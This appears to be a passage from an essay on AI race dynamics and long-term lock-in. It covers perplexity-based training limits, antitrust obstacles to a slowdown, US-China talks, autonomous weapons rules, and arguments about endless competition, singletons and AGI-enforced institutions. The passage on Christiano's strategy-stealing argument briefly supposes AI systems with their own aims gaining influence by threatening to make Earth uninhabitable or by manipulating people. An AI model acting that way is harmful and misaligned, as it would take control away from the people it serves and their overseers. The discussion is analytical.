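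OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested defining such a limit by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next words is one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies can calculate it with little computing power, and it changes fairly smoothly as models improve, so they could tell when they were approaching a limit.

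Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 4 December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company near the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The model could then become much better at hacking or research while its perplexity hardly changed.

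Kaplan's reply is also relevant to outside inspections. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates have usually been too high. If well-informed outsiders misjudge an American company that publishes a lot about its work, they may do worse with a secret Chinese or American project. Evaluators inside each company could use a combination of measures, such as computing power, perplexity and tests of dangerous abilities, which would be harder to game than perplexity alone.

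Within a week, both companies offered information that competitors usually keep secret. That is encouraging, although neither has yet accepted a limit that would stop it from training its next model.

### Why companies cannot simply agree among themselves

Competitors who agree to produce less, or to improve their products more slowly, can break antitrust law, because such agreements normally harm customers. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

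Companies may still slow down independently, even at the same time, but they may not promise each other to do so. The law therefore blocks the kind of promise that could take them from 2 to 3 in the game. It would also make it difficult to merge the leading teams, a step the race model supports.

Governments can remove this obstacle. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, or it could make a private agreement unnecessary by imposing the same limit on every company. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their opposition is reasonable, because companies could use a safety agreement to keep out new competitors or raise prices. A legal limit, with officials checking compliance, carries less of that risk.

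The Trump administration has shown that it can hold AI companies back. In the summer of 2026 it restricted several advanced models, as Fortune reports. Anthropic suspended two of them for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. These measures affected who could use the models but did not stop the companies from training new ones.

### Autonomous weapons

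Talks among many countries have moved more slowly. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

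Drones changed a great deal during those 13 years, and armies have gained experience with weapons they may now be reluctant to give up. The countries that best understand such weapons also have the most to lose from a ban. A smaller group could move faster, as the first signatories of the Montreal Protocol did, but an agreement on these weapons would achieve little without the United States, China and Russia.

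### Talking without slowing down

Between May and November 2026, the United States and China moved from promising to talk about AI to agreeing on an incident channel and a statement about military decisions, even as they quarrelled over chips. This suggests that competition does not make agreement between them impossible. But none of these measures prevents either country from training a more powerful model next month. Both governments also considered and rejected a direct proposal to slow down, even though the companies that would have had to slow down were asking for it, which is evidence that restraint is hard to achieve.

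Competition was only part of the reason. The two governments also disagreed about how dangerous the technology is and whether an agreement would be fair, and they had no working verification system. Leaders can change their minds about the danger and the fairness, and voters can sometimes change their leaders. In October, nearly two thirds of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, so a different president facing the same rival might have given Amodei and Altman a different answer.

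A stronger sign of progress would be a promise to give up an advantage, such as by delaying a model that one country could have trained first, and to let the other side check. The Cold War is a mixed precedent for what may follow an incident channel. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and banned most kinds of nuclear test that August. But they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing until 1986.

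## How long would the pressure last?

A country that cannot persuade its rivals to slow down may still keep its own institutions if it can withstand the competitive disadvantage until the race ends. But several writers have argued that the race will never end.

### The case for endless competition

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves. Much of what people value, including music, games, friendship and perhaps consciousness, takes time and energy. A mind that gave these up could do more work, earn more and pay for more copies of itself. Such minds would gradually outnumber those that gave up nothing, even if nobody wanted that result.

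The writer Scott Alexander generalised the argument in a 2014 essay. In one of his examples, a few rats arrive on an island full of food and have time to make art. Their descendants multiply until food runs short. A sect that gives up art to look for food then loses fewer members, and after enough generations no rat makes art. Alexander thinks this happens wherever competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest must copy them or disappear. In the end everyone has lost what they sacrificed, and their relative positions are about the same as before.

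Alexander also listed what has slowed such races: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers or voters, and coordination. Full automation would weaken at least the physical limits. For example, employers have to let workers sleep because exhausted people get less done, but that limit doesn't apply to machines.

The economist Robin Hanson (2009) argues in *This is the Dream Time* that income cannot keep rising forever. If it doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, while our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Population, however, can catch up with income. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, have far more children than their neighbours, and unless strong central controls stop them, such groups will eventually grow faster than the economy. Most of our distant descendants would then live near subsistence, though Hanson thinks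 they would be basically happy. He calls the present a "dreamtime", a brief period in which people are rich enough to act on beliefs and values that don't help them survive. One of his examples is the preference for democracy over the judgement of experts.

If Hanson is right, a population is free to choose its government only for a while. But these arguments predict the direction of change and give little indication of its speed. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, argues that the essay is too pessimistic because it seems to assume that everyone is completely selfish. According to the reply, niceness could win if people were only 95 per cent selfish. Whether that much goodwill is enough depends partly on how quickly the less scrupulous gain ground.

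### Fifty years and five hundred

Suppose two powers start out equal. The first reinvests all it can and grows at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The second grows at 9 per cent because it spends the difference on its own ends, such as longer holidays or human judges. After t years, the second power's share of the total is

1 / (1 + e^(0.01 × t))

The second power's share falls to about 38 per cent after 50 years, 27 per cent after 100 and less than 1 per cent after 500. If both powers stop growing at year 50, its share stays at 38 per cent. It has lost some influence but is still a great power, and its people have had 50 years of what they wanted.

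After 50 years the second power's economy is also 90 times its original size. Its falling share therefore hurts it only if the first power can use its larger economy against it, or if the two compete for something in fixed supply, such as land.

The slower power's loss of share depends on the growth gap multiplied by how long it lasts. A gap of 10 percentage points reduces that share as much in 50 years as a gap of 1 point does in 500. Full automation might open gaps that large, so even a short race could greatly reduce the slower power's share.

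### Running out of room and inventions

No known technology would allow growth of 10 per cent a year for 500 years. If the two powers began with the world's present energy use, and their energy use rose as fast as their output, after about 95 years they would need as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. After a little over 300 years they would need the Sun's entire output. The slower power's share would be about 28 per cent at the first limit and about 4 per cent at the second. Physical limits would end this kind of race, but perhaps too late to help the slower power.

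Inventions may also run out. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this state "technological maturity" in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Society would have discovered essentially everything it could, so no new weapon or industry would upset the existing order. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot.

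Hanson's forecast is a serious objection. He also expects discoveries to become rare, but he thinks competition will then bring people back to subsistence. When the total stops growing, a group can gain only at the expense of others, and a group that multiplies faster still crowds out the rest. One reader replied to Hanson that people are unlikely to stay free to reproduce, since whoever is in charge will probably restrict reproduction once it causes them problems. Governments could similarly limit how many copies of an AI system anyone may run. If Hanson is right, growth can stop without ending the pressure, and some institution would also have to enforce a limit on multiplication to end it.

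### When defence is easier than attack

A country would not need to match its rivals' growth if they could not take anything from it by force. In a defence-dominant world, holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it, so even weak states can survive. MacAskill acknowledges that such periods have always been temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. The pressure would end for good only if defence had the advantage when technology stopped changing.

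He thinks space settlement might bring this about, because a group that holds a star system might be able to defend it indefinitely. Settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI greatly speeds up technological progress. He estimates that a few minutes' or hours' worth of the Sun's energy would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. How people first divided the stars could then matter for as long as civilisation lasted. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the groups strongest at the time would gain most, while an auction would favour the richest.

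Hanson (2008) gives a reason for doubt in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, suggesting that long-distance weapons able to destroy a settlement and its colonists might be affordable. Settlers could then lose everything to a rival that could not occupy their system. The prospect of permanent ownership would also make competition fiercer beforehand, since latecomers could never catch up.

Strong defences on Earth would stop invasions, but a country's investors could still leave and its suppliers could still raise their prices. The same defences would also protect dictatorships from outside intervention as effectively as they protected democracies from conquest.

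### One power at the top

Bostrom's answer to endless competition was a singleton, his term for a world with a single highest-level decision-maker that can prevent threats to its own position. This decision-maker could be a world government, a dictator or an AI system, and it could, for example, tax minds that did nothing but multiply. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) argues that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one would solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable while many independent powers exist. *The Future of Darwinism* quotes his view that it is "more likely true than not" that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

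A binding agreement might also prevent further contests. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build their military and police machines to obey a treaty, and let each other verify this. To do so, they would need to read an AI system's aims from its parameters, which nobody can yet do reliably. The United States and China are a long way from such a treaty. So far they have agreed on little more than an incident channel and a statement about military decisions.

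The main objection to a singleton is that competition may continue inside it. Alexander described a monarch as someone who has permanently won every competition and is therefore free of the pressure everyone else faces. Several readers replied that real monarchs never stop competing to stay in power, because they depend on generals and officials who can replace them. A ruler with robot soldiers and AI officials might not depend on such people.

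MacAskill also expects a world dictator to be worse than a person chosen at random, because people who win contests for power are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. And a dictator doesn't have to listen to anyone who disagrees, which makes moral progress less likely.

Hanson has a different reason to worry about a world without rivals. *Dreamtime Drift* links his 2009 essay to his present concern about cultural drift, in which a society's values change without enough selection to remove the harmful ones. Competition can destroy things people value, but it also exposes failing governments. A singleton that made a serious mistake could not learn from a more successful neighbour.

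### Institutions that do not wear out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the mental work that people can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve almost any set of values, and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

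They use "lock-in" to mean a large and lasting fall in uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run. Many outcomes are possible before a lock-in, and only a few of them remain likely afterwards. Society can still change within that narrower range.

Regimes in the past have fallen because foreigners intervened, leaders aged and died, or new technologies and social changes favoured other values. Rebels and disloyal officials have brought down others. The case that AGI could remove these dangers has three parts:

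1. **Preserving information.** A constitution on paper cannot explain what its authors meant, but an AI system that understood their intentions could be stored exactly. Suppose a computer keeps five copies of every digit, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong by the next check. The majority will be wrong only about once in 100 million checks, and more copies make errors rarer still.
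2. **Carrying out intentions.** A government could give an AI system the goal of enforcing the constitution, along with control of the courts, police or army. Later systems might drift as they learned, so officials or machines could reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.
3. **Preventing disruption.** Machines that shared the constitution's aims would not rebel, and advanced AI could foresee and manage most natural disasters. A government that dominated the world, or could not be conquered, would have no need to fear foreign intervention.

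This argument addresses whether such institutions are feasible, not whether anyone will or should build them. MacAskill thinks someone probably will try, because rulers throughout history have tried to entrench themselves and their beliefs. He adds that rulers might no longer die of old age, and that they could design the minds of new citizens to approve of the regime. A dictator who did that would have little need for surveillance.

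Entrenchment can also begin before the technology for permanent lock-in exists. MacAskill describes a world government that is very likely to keep power for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If a government has a 10 per cent risk of losing power in the first stage and halves that risk at each later one, its chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent a stage, its chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, would be only 35 per cent, and it would almost certainly fall in the end. The argument therefore depends on the government using each period in power to make the next one safer.

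Even people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history, calls his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*. The argument assumes that engineers can give an AI system exactly the aims they intend. If they fail, the result might be just as permanent but not what anyone wanted. A constitution must also cover situations its drafters never imagined. If Madison could be consulted today, he could explain what he meant by a free press, but he would have to decide for the first time how it applies to machines that write newspapers.

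Durable institutions don't end competition on their own either. If one country locked in its constitution, a rival that was still free to experiment might find better rules and outgrow it. MacAskill says that lock-in within a country would last indefinitely only if the country came to dominate the world or could permanently hold a share of power. AGI could preserve a political order after competitive pressure had ended, but something else might have to end that pressure first.

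### Competing now and choosing later

In the example of the two powers, the second fell behind because it spent resources on its own ends from the start. It could instead have also grown at 10 per cent and delayed that spending until the race was over.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the lock-in report, worked through an extreme version of this idea in 2012. He imagined two civilisations spreading through space. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill it with happy people, and the "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes at each star they reach. The Locusts seem certain to win because they put all their resources into expanding.

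Shulman argued that the Locusts would have almost no advantage over the Eudaimonians. A probe must carry an enormous amount of information for navigation and manufacturing, and an instruction to start making people happy later would add perhaps a billionth to it. Since the probe also carries fuel and machinery, the extra weight might slow it by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year. At nearly the speed of light, they would arrive about four days after the Locusts.

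Because the universe is expanding, probes can reach only a limited number of galaxies, and the race would end before such a small delay mattered. In a limitless universe, even that delay would eventually decide the race. The instruction would probably survive the journey, because computers can compare copies and correct errors far more reliably than living things can.

Hanson accepted the logic but replied that it required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient person. Another critic thought a civilisation might never be able to relax, because it might have to keep using all its resources to defend what it had captured.

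*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, applies similar reasoning to a conflict on Earth. He supposes that people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and that AI systems with other aims control 1 per cent. If people split into 99 groups, each with the same resources and skill as the AI, no group starts at a disadvantage, so all of them can expect to finish level with it. People should therefore expect to keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the future. The name comes from games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move can never hurt. The second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could copy it.

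Christiano's argument assumes that for any strategy that serves an AI's aims, people have a matching strategy that gains them as much influence, which they can later use for whatever they decide they want. He listed eleven ways this might be false. The most basic is that people may not know how to build AI that serves them as effectively as the other AI serves itself. An AI system could also threaten to make Earth uninhabitable, which people could not credibly threaten because they need air and food and the AI does not. AI systems might manipulate people into giving up their aims. Finally, some people care mostly about the near future and might not try to gain long-term influence.

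The argument for patience gives countries some hope, but patience would be much harder for them than for space probes. If a country postpones its own aims for 50 years, many of its citizens will be old or dead before it returns to them. Voters may refuse to wait, and a dictator who forces people to wait may never deliver what he promised. In 1961, after decades of sacrifice for heavy industry, the Soviet Communist Party promised its people an abundance of goods by 1980, but the abundance did not come.

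Patience also works better for some aims than for others. A country can put off parks and shorter working hours and return to them later, but it cannot so easily put off keeping people in control of their government. If the winning strategy is to hand the army and the ministries to AI, a country that copies it may have nobody left with the power to change back. Christiano's argument requires that people can still redirect their influence afterwards, and some winning strategies take away that ability.

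### Which institutions would remain

If competition lasts decades and the order that follows lasts thousands of years, the institutions in place when competition ends will shape far more lives than the competition itself. MacAskill's hopeful example is the American constitution, written in the 1780s, whose liberal values have survived in a recognisable form for over two centuries. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and a later world order used AI to enforce those values, the framers' choice could influence the distant future.

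The number of people who share power at that point could matter as much as their values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers goals that many people share but none would pay much for alone. Suppose 100 people control all resources equally, and each values a dollar spent on their own project at 1 and a dollar anyone spends on reducing suffering at 0.05. Acting alone, each spends everything on their own project. If they can make a binding agreement to spend everything on reducing suffering, each values the result at 5 for every dollar they contribute, because the other 99 each contribute a dollar too. A single ruler with the same preferences would have nobody to bargain with and would spend everything on their own project.

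Forethought found that coordination and widely shared power increased spending on shared goals under most types of preferences it examined. Neither would increase that spending if people gave a fixed fraction of their resources to shared goals whatever others did. Some shared goals could be worthless or cruel, so agreement doesn't guarantee a good result.

A defender of the argument from competition can accept all this and still say that people will have no choice about which institutions remain, because competition will already have eliminated the others. By the time growth stops, every surviving government might spend nothing on its people and let machines decide. The later freedom to choose would then belong to rulers who had survived because they were ruthless.

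This reply is strongest if the race is long or the growth gap is large. With a gap of 1 percentage point, the more generous power still holds 38 per cent of the total after 50 years, which is enough to bargain over what comes next. With a gap of 10 points, it holds less than 1 per cent and would need allies or very strong defences to have any say.

A race that ends within a few years would give competition much less time to select among institutions. MacAskill expects that even a small lead could become decisive if AI capabilities grew fast enough. The winner would probably be whichever country or alliance started ahead, perhaps partly because of its chip factories, its universities and luck. It would come out of the race with the constitution it already had, plus any emergency powers its government had taken along the way. Its citizens could still influence both. For people in other countries,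 the winner's choice of government might then matter more than their own.
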